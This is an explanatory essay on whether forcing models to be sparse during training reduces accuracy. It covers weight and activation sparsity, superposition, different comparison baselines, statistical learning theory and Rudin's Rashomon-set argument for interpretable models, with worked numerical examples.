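# Does enforcing sparsity during training cost accuracy?

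## What enforcing sparsity means and how its cost is measured

In machine learning, sparsity means that most entries are zero. A model is a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit a set of examples. Sparsity can apply to those numbers, to the values the model computes from them, or to the inputs it relies on. Engineers often want it for speed. Interpretability researchers, who study how models reach their outputs, want it because people can follow a computation with few parts. For example, a loan officer can check a credit score if it depends on four facts about an applicant, but not if it depends on four thousand.

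Enforcing sparsity during training means the model has to learn its task while most of these entries stay at zero. Many researchers expect such a model to predict worse than a dense model, which is trained without this constraint. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) describe this as the prevailing assumption in interpretability research in *Sparse CLIP*. They say it is why the field has focused on post-hoc methods, which explain a model only after it has been trained.

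If sparse training loses little accuracy, developers can train understandable models directly, and the computation that produces a prediction also explains it. If it loses a lot, they will keep training dense models and need a second tool to explain them afterwards, such as a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rebuilds a finished model's activations from a few active features). In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe the difference between these approaches as one of fidelity. Most post-hoc tools approximate the model, so their explanations can differ from what it computes. In an intrinsically interpretable design, the understandable parts lie on the path from input to output, and changing one of them changes the output. They also note that for a long time only simple models, such as linear and additive ones, met this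 standard, and that these were too weak for hard language tasks.

### Kinds of sparsity

The most familiar kind of sparsity is found in models of tabular data, such as spreadsheets. Suppose a hospital records 200 columns for each patient. A sparse linear model gives 195 of them a coefficient of zero and predicts from a weighted sum of the other five. A sparse rule list predicts with three or four "if ... then" rules and uses only the columns in those rules. An additive model, which sums one curve per column, is sparse when most of its curves are flat at zero. In each case, enforcing sparsity means keeping the number of features or rules small, and the finished model may be short enough to fit on a card.

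A neural network has more places to put zeros. It consists of layers of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The weights are fixed after training, while the units' outputs, called activations, depend on the input.

Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. A layer of 1,000 units that takes input from 1,000 others has a million possible weights. If one in a thousand is non-zero, the average unit has one incoming connection instead of a thousand. The sparsest language models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) are roughly this sparse.

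Activation sparsity means that only a few units are non-zero on any one input, though the weights may all be non-zero. In a layer of 1,000 units, a photograph of a dog might activate eight and a photograph of a lorry eight others, so the layer as a whole can still respond to many different inputs.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have attention links, which carry information from one position in a text to another. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every position takes a little information from all the positions it can access. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) show why this makes a model hard to understand in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, using a small transformer that adds two-digit numbers. After ordinary training, the model adds correctly but spreads information about each digit across all the positions, so its algorithm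 is very hard to work out from the links. When they penalise links, the model still adds correctly and uses few enough links to follow by eye.

The L0 of a vector or matrix is its number of non-zero entries, so a lower L0 means more sparsity. A model can have a low L0 in one place and a high L0 in another, so the word "sparse" is ambiguous on its own. Mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of many parallel blocks, are often called sparse, but Gao and Rajaram's group count them as weight-dense because almost all of their weights are non-zero. The group's own transformers combine extreme weight sparsity with a much milder limit on activations, about one in four of which is non-zero.

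### Imposing sparsity during training

Training calculates how the loss, a measure of prediction error, would change if each number in the model moved slightly, and then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. This method cannot reduce L0, the count of non-zero entries, because L0's derivative is zero almost everywhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. For example, shrinking an entry from 0.8 to 0.7 does not change the count. Researchers therefore use substitutes for L0.

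The classic one is the L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the entries to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here the zᵢ are the weights or activations that should become sparse, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For any non-zero entry the slope of the penalty is λ, however small the entry already is. An entry therefore goes all the way to zero if it reduces the task loss by less than λ per unit of its size. The remaining entries also shrink, which can hurt predictions without adding zeros. A network can also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, as Barez and colleagues describe for sparse autoencoders. If it halves its activations and doubles the weights applied to them, its output stays the same and the penalty halves, but no new zeros appear. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the size of those weights.

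TopK sets sparsity directly by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero. The designer therefore knows L0 in advance, and the remaining activations keep their size. But every input gets the same number of active units, whether it needs two or two hundred. Draye and colleagues found TopK unworkable for attention links because their sparsified GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, kept 0.22% of its links. That is far fewer than one per position on average, and even K = 1 cannot go that low. They instead gave each link an on-off gate and penalised the expected number of open gates, which is a sum of probabilities and so has a slope that training can follow.

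A third method is to apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, to a very wide layer. This can leave most of the layer's units at zero on any given input without a penalty or quota, as in the image-text models of Qin and colleagues.

These methods can produce different outputs from the same values. Suppose a layer produces 3.0, 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 and −1.5. TopK with K = 2 keeps 3.0 and 0.9. ReLU keeps those two and 0.1. An L1 penalty that pulls every value towards zero by 0.5 leaves 2.5, 0.4 and −1.0. ReLU and the penalty both leave three non-zero values, but they keep different ones, and the penalty shrinks all three. If a sparse model predicts badly, the cause may therefore be the zeros themselves or the method that produced them.

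The direct way to make weights sparse is to keep only the largest after each training step. Gao and colleagues update all of their transformers' weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser, then set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, leaving every matrix with the same fraction of non-zero weights. They start with a dense network and gradually reduce that fraction. They still compute gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection removed at one step can return later.

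### Superposition

The hope that sparsity helps understanding rests largely on a hypothesis about what goes wrong in dense networks. Many of their units are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can come about. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Such packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions is superposition. Its price is interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features seldom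 collide and the price stays low. (The sparsity in this experiment belongs to the data. Nobody constrained the network.)

Researchers expect a network with few connections or few active units to be easier to interpret because it has less room to spread one concept over many units. The same reasoning implies that sparsity should reduce accuracy. Superposition lets a narrow layer represent more features than its width would otherwise allow, so a network of the same width that can't overlap its features has to drop some. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are in some sense noisy simulations of much larger, very sparse ones. If so, the fair comparison for a dense model is a wider sparse model, and testing at equal width puts the sparse model at a disadvantage.

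Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, so this account is less certain there than the neat pentagon suggests. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough units for every feature. A sparse unit can also still respond to several unrelated things.

### Four comparisons

The claim that sparsity reduces accuracy is incomplete until we know which sparse and dense models were compared and what they had in common. Researchers have held at least four different things equal in these comparisons.

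The simplest way to measure the effect of sparsity is to force most of a model's weights to zero and compare it with a dense model that has the same architecture and total number of parameters. Gao and Rajaram's group found that, with total size fixed, increasing weight sparsity clearly worsened their transformers' predictions but made the models easier to interpret.

One can also compare networks with the same number of non-zero parameters, letting the sparse network be wider, and here the sparse network is often more accurate. *Pre-Defined Sparse Neural Networks with Hardware Acceleration* (2018) reports that large, sparse networks generally outperform small, dense ones with the same number of trainable parameters. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) found that accuracy rose with width at a fixed number of weights, up to a certain width. One reason is that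 connections can be placed in different ways in a sparse network but not in a small dense one. Gao and Rajaram's group estimate that the information in this placement grows with L0 · log N, where L0 is the number of non-zero parameters and N is the total number, so a wider network with the same L0 can express more.

The figures below are invented. They show how a single sparse model can lose on the first comparison and win on the second.

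| Invented model | Total weights | Non-zero weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Sparse | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 88% |
| Small dense | 100,000 | 100,000 | 85% |
| Wider sparse | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 90% |

The sparse model is two points worse than the large dense model, which has the same total size, and three points better than the small dense model, which has the same number of non-zero weights. Both results are accurate, so whether sparsity appears to help or hurt depends on which dense model is the baseline.

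Sparse models compare less well with dense ones at equal compute than at equal non-zero weights. In theory, the sparse model in the table needs a tenth of the multiplications of the large dense one. But ordinary hardware also performs the multiplications by zero, so the two models need about the same compute to run unless special software skips the zeros. Sparse models can compare even less well during training, because the search for good connections also takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable capability. They see room for improvement but doubt that networks with scattered zeros will ever be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

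Finally, one can compare loss-matched models, letting the sparse model be as large as it needs to be to reach the dense model's loss. The first and last rows of the table are an example, if equal accuracy stands in for equal loss, and there the sparse model has three times the total size. When Gao and Rajaram's group compared sparse and dense transformers of similar loss, the circuits in the sparse ones (the units and connections that suffice for a given behaviour) were about 16 times smaller. That result should be considered alongside the compute the sparse models required. Because loss is held equal, any disadvantage of sparsity has to be measured in size, training time or hardware rather than accuracy.

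Draye and colleagues build this comparison into training by minimising the number of attention links while keeping the loss under a ceiling. They set the ceiling close to the original model's loss (3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo-7B), so the losses are similar by design. They found that the models could meet the ceiling with only 0.22% and 0.44% of their links, respectively. Because they added sparsity by further training models that were already trained as dense, the result does not show how much performance a model would lose if it were sparse from the start of training.

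Comparisons of tabular models usually give each method the same data and let it be as large or small as its design allows. They rarely match the number of parameters, so a five-line rule list may be compared with an ensemble of a thousand decision trees.

### Loss, accuracy and other tasks

Accuracy can also be measured in more than one way. One measure is training loss, the error on the examples from which the model learns. At equal total size, sparsity cannot improve the best achievable training loss, because the dense model could adopt any weights that the sparse model can. An imperfect training procedure may still miss the dense model's best weights.

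This argument does not apply to test accuracy, the share of correct answers on new examples. A dense model can fit chance patterns in its training sample, and a constraint that prevents this may raise both training loss and test accuracy. *Pre-Defined Sparse Neural Networks with Hardware Acceleration* reports cases in which the best result for a given network size came at less than full density. The benefit should be greatest where data are scarce and noisy, as tabular data often are. It should be smaller for large language models, which usually see most of their training text only a few times and so have little opportunity to memorise such patterns.

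Loss and accuracy also don't always change together. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, both are correct, but the second has the lower loss. Small differences in loss may therefore leave accuracy unchanged, or they may add up over a long text.

Researchers can also measure sparsity's effect on tasks other than the one in the training objective. Gao and Rajaram's group define capability as loss on Python code, but two transformers with the same average loss can still differ on a particular programming problem. Results on such tasks can also conflict within one experiment. The better of Qin and colleagues' two large sparse models classified images slightly more accurately on average than its dense counterpart, but was worse at matching images to their captions.

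## The view that sparsity costs accuracy

The simplest reason to expect a cost is that a sparsity constraint only takes options away.

### The constraint argument

Let H be the set of all models that a training procedure can choose from, such as every possible setting of a network's weights. Let Hₛ be the sparse models in that set, and let L(h) be the loss of model h on the training examples. Then:

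min L(h) over Hₛ ≥ min L(h) over H

The inequality holds because the best sparse model is also in H. It holds for any data, loss function and kind of sparsity, provided that every sparse model is in H. A sparse network that is wider than the dense network it is compared with falls outside H, so the inequality does not apply to it.

The gap in accuracy between a dense model and a sparse one can be zero or very large. Suppose an outcome y is the sum of ten independent features, each with variance 1, plus noise of variance 2 that no model can predict. Variances of independent quantities add, so y has variance 12. A linear model that uses all ten features explains 10/12 of that variance, or 83%. A sparse model with three features explains 3/12, or 25%, whichever three it uses. Better training cannot close this gap, because no feature carries information about another.

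The example is a hard case for sparsity because its features are independent. If every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, three of them could partly replace the other seven and would explain about 80% of the variance, compared with 96% for all ten.

These figures describe the best possible models, with coefficients known exactly. In practice a researcher has to estimate the coefficients from a sample, and more coefficients mean more overfitting to chance patterns, so the inequality does not settle test accuracy. If the features are normally distributed and the researcher fits k of them by least squares to n cases, the expected squared error on a new case is:

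unexplained variance × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

With all ten independent features, the unexplained variance is 2. With three it is 9, since the seven missing features act as extra noise. At 100 cases, the expected error is 2.2 for the dense model and 9.3 for the sparse one. The sparse model does better only with fewer than 13 cases, and with so few cases both models predict worse than always guessing the average.

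The result changes if seven of the features matter little. Let each of them contribute a variance of 0.01 instead of 1. Dropping them now raises the unexplained variance only from 2 to 2.07, and the three-feature model predicts better at every sample size below 211. At 50 cases its expected error is 2.2, against 2.5 for the model with all ten features. (This assumes that the researcher knows in advance which three matter. Finding them from the same data would use up part of the gain.)

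### When a restriction raises or lowers error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, turned this reasoning into a general theory. They assume only that someone can judge whether each classifier is interpretable without looking at the training data, and they leave interpretability itself undefined. They model enforcement as restricting training to the classifiers judged interpretable. These could be, for instance, the decision trees below a certain size or the linear models with few non-zero coefficients.

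They then split a trained model's error on new cases into two parts:

test error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the additional error from training on a finite sample, which causes training to miss that best model. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, by the same argument as for training loss, but it may lower the estimation error because a smaller class offers fewer ways to overfit. Accuracy therefore falls if the increase in approximation error is larger than the decrease in estimation error, and rises if it is smaller.

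How much estimation error a restriction can remove depends on the amount of data. For classifiers with two possible answers, Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard result that, with high probability, the gap between training and test error is at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the size of the largest set of examples it can fit perfectly under any labelling. If n is far larger than d, even the unrestricted class has little estimation error, so a restriction can remove almost none, and any rise in approximation error lowers accuracy. The view that sparsity reduces accuracy is therefore most plausible when data are plentiful and the pattern is complicated.

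The restricted class can even lose its advantage in estimation. When a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to d/n, much faster than √(d/n). With 100,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is 0.01 for a dense class that has a capacity of 1,000 and a nearly perfect member. It is about 0.03 for a sparse class that has a capacity of 100 and whose best member still makes a fair number of mistakes.

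A restriction can also make a good model harder to find. For example, a doctor could check the three-term rule "fever and cough, or rash and headache, or age over 70 and breathlessness" in seconds. Yet no known algorithm can reliably learn accurate rules of this form in a reasonable time as the number of variables grows, and complexity theorists have shown that none exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Learning becomes manageable if the answer can take another form. Any three-term rule is equivalent to a list of clauses that must all hold, such as "fever or rash or age over 70". With 50 yes/no variables there are a million possible clauses, and a computer can start with all of them and remove each one that some positive case violates. This needs more data and produces an answer that few people could read, but it is accurate. The approximation error of the readable class is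 zero because it contains a perfect model, but training may still not find that model. A sparse neural network could lose accuracy in the same way even if good sparse weights exist.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) builds on this framework and reduces the question to whether any of the accurate models is interpretable. If none is, interpretability requires giving up some accuracy, but otherwise there need be no trade-off.

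We can't tell from the theory which situation a given dataset is in. Its bounds are worst cases, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that a trained model may generalise much better than the bounds imply. A dense network can be flexible enough to memorise its training data and still predict well, in which case there would be little overfitting for a sparsity constraint to reduce. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can occur.

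### The capacity argument

A neural network's approximation error depends on how many features a layer of a given width can represent. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show how much of this capacity a layer can lose when it is prevented from using superposition.

Their basic network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then rebuilds the original values as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W holds the weights and b is a list of constants. Its loss is the squared error of each rebuilt feature, weighted by that feature's importance. Storing an extra feature lowers the loss, but interference between overlapping features raises it. Without the ReLU, interference always raises the loss by more than the extra feature lowers it, so the network never stores more features than h has dimensions. With the ReLU, storing more can reduce the loss overall, because the ReLU removes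 any interference that would make a rebuilt value negative.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniformly random between 0 and 1. A network without superposition stores one feature perfectly and always outputs the average value of the other. Its expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. A network with superposition stores one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative one. It reconstructs both exactly unless both are active, in which case they partly cancel. Its expected loss is p²/3.

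| Chance that each feature is active | Loss without superposition | Loss with superposition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 9.25 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 99.25 |

The ratio of the loss without superposition to the loss with it is 1/p − 3/4, where p is the fraction of the time each feature is active. Forbidding superposition does not increase the loss when the features are active more than about 57% of the time, but it multiplies the loss about a hundredfold when they are active 1% of the time. Elhage and colleagues derived losses for such cases and compared them with trained networks, varying how rare the features were and how much the additional feature mattered. The trained networks switched sharply between using superposition and not using it, much as the theory predicted.

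How rarely features are active also matters when a network has to compute something. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two units, so 40 units can handle only 20 features. Every unit handled a single feature when each feature was active at least 30% of the time, but many features when each was active 0.1% of the time. Hänni and colleagues later proved that superposition helps networks emulate circuits efficiently, according to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

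Many features of language are far rarer than 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens. One such feature hardly affects the loss, but if there are very many, a network that has to drop them all could become noticeably worse.

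Elhage and colleagues also removed superposition from their toy networks by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, but the loss rose because the penalty in effect deleted every feature below a certain importance. Of their results, this comes closest to showing directly that sparsity during training reduces accuracy. They expected a large drop in performance in real models too, if the number of units stayed fixed.

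That last condition limits the argument, because a wider network might recover the loss. Whether widening is practical depends on how much compute the extra units need. Elhage and colleagues imagined a model that uses compute only for active units. Splitting a unit that serves five rare features into five separate units would then add almost no compute, because the five would seldom be active together. Their preliminary calculations suggested that superposition would no longer be the best strategy in such a model. They considered the model too optimistic, but mixture-of-experts designs partly achieve this saving by skipping whole blocks of units.

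The argument also assumes that overlap between features is always useful. Lecomte and colleagues found polysemantic units in networks with spare units, where the overlap saved no space. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* attributes these polysemantic units to sparse regularisation or noise, so separating their features should not reduce accuracy.

### How the belief spread

Many people first saw the idea of a trade-off in a chart by Gunning (2016). It appeared in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for researchers seeking funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and plotted about fifteen kinds of model by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was the most accurate and the least explainable, and decision trees were the reverse. The slide was labeled "notional" and included no dataset, measured accuracy or test of whether anyone understood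 the models. Cynthia Rudin later criticized this lack of evidence.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), appeared a day before the presentation. DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability but cited no experiment for it. The programme was meant to reduce that tension, and DARPA asked for models that were easier to explain and still performed well. It listed Bayesian rule lists, which Rudin had helped to develop, as one of several promising directions, but acknowledged that such models might perform less than optimally.

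In 2019, Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* as a "notional graph" and softened the claim slightly, writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. Turek's later DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still showed it with the same label. Dziugaite and colleagues reproduced it as an example of the belief they wanted to examine, and found similar statements in many papers, including well-known work on medical prediction.

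Even with real measurements, such a chart would be weak evidence about sparsity. A decision tree and a deep network differ in almost every respect, so comparing their accuracy cannot show how a sparsity constraint would affect the accuracy of either one.

Later papers also cite older research on learned representations for this belief, but the cited works support it only loosely. Qin and colleagues, for instance, give four references for calling the belief a widespread assumption. One is Koh and colleagues' paper on concept bottleneck models, which make predictions only through named concepts and can lose whatever information those concepts leave out. The other three are a neuroscience paper, a paper on an image model and a magazine article.

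In the 1996 neuroscience paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field tried to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond as they do. They trained an algorithm to describe natural images with a code in which only a few elements are active at once. Each element it learned responded to a small, oriented patch of the image at a particular scale, much like the simple cells. The training objective balanced sparsity against the error in rebuilding the image, but the algorithm had no labels to predict, so it could not show any loss of classification accuracy. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), paid particular attention to codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. Using a wider code like this is also the usual way to make up for the capacity that sparsity removes.

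The image model, beta-VAE (Higgins and colleagues, 2017), compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. During training, a factor called β scales a penalty on how much information the numbers carry. When β is above 1, each number tends to track a single property, such as an object's position, but the rebuilt images tend to lose detail. However, the penalty does not require most of the numbers to be zero, and poorer reconstruction need not mean lower accuracy on a later task.

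Researchers now tend to hold a milder version of the belief. In their 2026 survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues describe the trade-off as severe in the past and argue that a model can be interpretable and still perform well. They still list a drawback for each type of design. They say strong sparsity constraints can complicate training and, if developers tune them badly, may reduce what a model can express or its robustness.

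### Systems that resist short description

In the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that capable AI systems may have no simple description. They compare such systems to the weather and living organisms, which scientists rarely try to explain from their smallest parts. A current model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, whom they quote, made a similar point in 2018. He said that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

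Their other main argument is that although a summary can keep a model's main patterns, much of the model's complexity handles rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Failures in those cases are often dangerous.

Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize the effort to reverse-engineer finished models, and they mention sparse autoencoders only as one disappointing tool for doing so. Their evidence is a list of post-hoc methods that gave unreliable or partial explanations. They do not discuss sparse training or compare the accuracy of sparse and dense models, so their article cannot support the claim that Qin and colleagues cite it for.

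One can still extend the argument to sparse training. If a task needs a large amount of stored detail, a model small enough to read in full cannot hold it and will make mistakes that a larger model avoids. This is a serious objection to using a five-line rule list for translation or programming, but it is much weaker against large sparse networks. A network that activates only 50 units on each input can still have millions in total, enough to keep a separate unit for each of many rare situations. Nobody could read the whole network, but a person might be able to follow the few parts that produced a particular answer.

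Researchers who measure only average accuracy can miss losses that sparsity causes on rare cases. Suppose a sparse model matches a dense one except on the rarest one in a thousand inputs, where the dense model is always right and the sparse model always wrong. The sparse model's average accuracy is then only a tenth of a percentage point lower, which would count as a tie in most benchmark comparisons.

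## Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers of high-stakes models often lose no accuracy by choosing a model they can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2019), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She accepts that some high-stakes tasks may need a black box, meaning a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow, but she had not yet encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, electricity supply and credit.

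Rudin's main claim is about tables whose columns already mean something to a person, such as age or number of previous arrests. She writes that when such data is well prepared, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often predict no better than short rule lists or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability. She adds that tuning one algorithm can change its accuracy more than replacing it with another. The article is a commentary with no new benchmark, so these claims rest on her experience and the studies she cites.

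Rudin's idea of interpretability is also broader than sparsity. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the field. For example, an analyst might require a predicted risk to rise with a particular measurement. She considers sparsity a useful measure of interpretability for tabular data, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. But she thinks sparsity in the pixels makes no sense for images.

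### Fixed datasets and real projects

Rudin objects that DARPA's chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also argues that it encourages an unfair comparison between a 2018 deep network and CART, a 1984 decision-tree algorithm that chooses its splits by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best overall tree. She adds that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it predicts worse.

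The chart also seems to show several algorithms applied to one fixed dataset. Rudin argues that in a real project analysts look at the first results, correct the data and train again, and that understanding the model helps them do this better. Her example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City's electricity grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the models and reprocessing the data helped much more, because this exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how they were created. The most accurate models the team found were sparse.

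Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that none of the complex methods the team tried in this project improved on logistic regression. Power engineers could comment on the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset.

An experiment that gives every algorithm the same data cannot detect this benefit. However, analysts can also train a black box on the corrected dataset. The New York case is therefore better evidence for using an interpretable model during development than for using one in the finished system. It is also a single project with unusually messy records.

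A model that needs many inputs can also lose accuracy in use because of data-entry errors. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent). With a rule list that needs three facts, only 3% of cases would contain an error, a difference that doesn't show up in tests on clean data.

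### Explanations of black boxes

Explaining a black box requires a second model, and Rudin argues that this second model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched everything the black box computes, it could replace the black box. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, the second model is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation may predict the same outputs as a black box but misdescribe how the black box reaches them. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has studied, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the black box never uses it. Rudin would call the second model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since they only approximately reconstruct a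 network's activations.

This argument shows that explanations of black boxes are imperfect, but an imperfect summary may still be good enough for some purposes. It also gives no evidence about whether interpretable models are accurate. Rudin's policy proposals combine the two issues. She suggests governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

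### The Rashomon argument

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate, simple models in many fields. It takes its name from *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of these models:

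Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, and f_best is the model in F with the lowest loss. The analyst chooses the margin ε. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 21%.

Rudin argues that a finite dataset often permits many accurate models that make different predictions. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes one simple enough to understand.

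Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when this reasoning holds. They began with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from a complex class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the complex models are in the Rashomon set, a sample of 526 will almost certainly contain one of them, and the best simple model has at least a 99% probability of coming close to the best complex one. If only 0.1% are in the set, the sample has to be 5,156 models.

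Real simple models are not a random sample. Linear models with three features, for instance, are a tiny and special part of all linear models. Semenova and her co-authors therefore proved a second result, which requires three things:

- Every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ, where distance measures how much their predictions differ.
- Similar models have similar losses: two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most K·δ, for some constant K.
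- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain at least one whole ball of models, meaning everything within δ of some central model.

The simple model nearest the centre of such a ball must be inside the ball, so it is in the Rashomon set. If the set contains several such balls that don't overlap, it contains several simple models.

The argument depends mostly on the first condition. Suppose a simple model lies at distance δ from the best complex model. The simple model's loss is at most K·δ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set whenever K·δ is at most ε, however few other models the set contains. But people who expect sparsity to reduce accuracy doubt that any simple model is this close to the best complex one.

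A large Rashomon set without this closeness does not guarantee a sparse model. In the earlier example, the outcome is the sum of ten independent features and noise of variance 2. A linear model that gives feature i the weight wᵢ has an expected squared error of 2 + Σᵢ(1 − wᵢ)². If ε is 0.12, which is 1% of the outcome's variance, infinitely many models are in the set, with weights that can range from about 0.65 to 1.35. But dropping a feature sets its weight to zero and adds 1 to the error, which is more than ε allows, so the set contains no sparse model.

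Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice, so they looked for indirect evidence in 38 public datasets, nearly all of them ordinary tables. They trained five kinds of model on each, from logistic regression to random forests. To estimate the size of the Rashomon set, they sampled hundreds of thousands of decision trees of depth seven and measured the fraction that came within five percentage points of the best error rate, which they call the Rashomon ratio. All five kinds of model performed similarly on the datasets with the largest ratios, and the team found no large-ratio dataset where the models' performance differed widely.

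This is weaker support than it may seem. "Similarly" here means within about five percentage points, which could hide a loss of accuracy that matters to a hospital or a bank. The ratios that counted as large were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, so the random-sample result would apply only to a simple class with more than 10³⁹ members. The authors note that correlated features or an overly broad class can make the ratio artificially small. The algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios, so a large Rashomon set cannot be the only reason for similar performance.

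### Overlapping features

Sparse models do much better when features carry the same information. Suppose ten columns are near-copies of one hidden factor z, like ten similar measures of a patient's fitness. Each column is x = z + e, where z has variance 1 and e is a separate error with variance 0.01. The outcome is y = z + noise, where the noise also has variance 1, so no model can explain more than half of the variance of y.

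A model that uses one column explains 1/(1.01 × 2), or 49.5%, of the variance. Averaging all ten columns reduces the variance of the column error to 0.001, so the model explains 1/(1.001 × 2), or 49.95%. The other nine columns add less than half a percentage point. With ε at 1% of the variance of y, the Rashomon set contains all ten one-column models and infinitely many weighted mixtures.

The analyst can then pick the column that is cheapest to collect or easiest to check, a freedom Rudin sees as an advantage. Critics call decision trees unstable because a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin suspects that this often happens because many trees are about equally good. If so, an expert can choose the most understandable one without losing accuracy.

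The noise in y also helps the sparse model. If y were equal to z, one column would explain 99.0% of the variance and ten would explain 99.9%, so the one-column model would leave about ten times as much unexplained. With the noise, it leaves only about 1% more.

### How noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, studied the effect of noise more generally. Their noise is randomness in the outcome, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find a job, as well as clerical errors in recording it. They describe a path from noise to simple models in four steps:

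1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, the variance of its error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then flips 20% of the labels, the model appears wrong on 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.19.
2. With more variance, training error becomes a worse guide to error on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and choose a simpler class of models.
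4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler model may also perform well.

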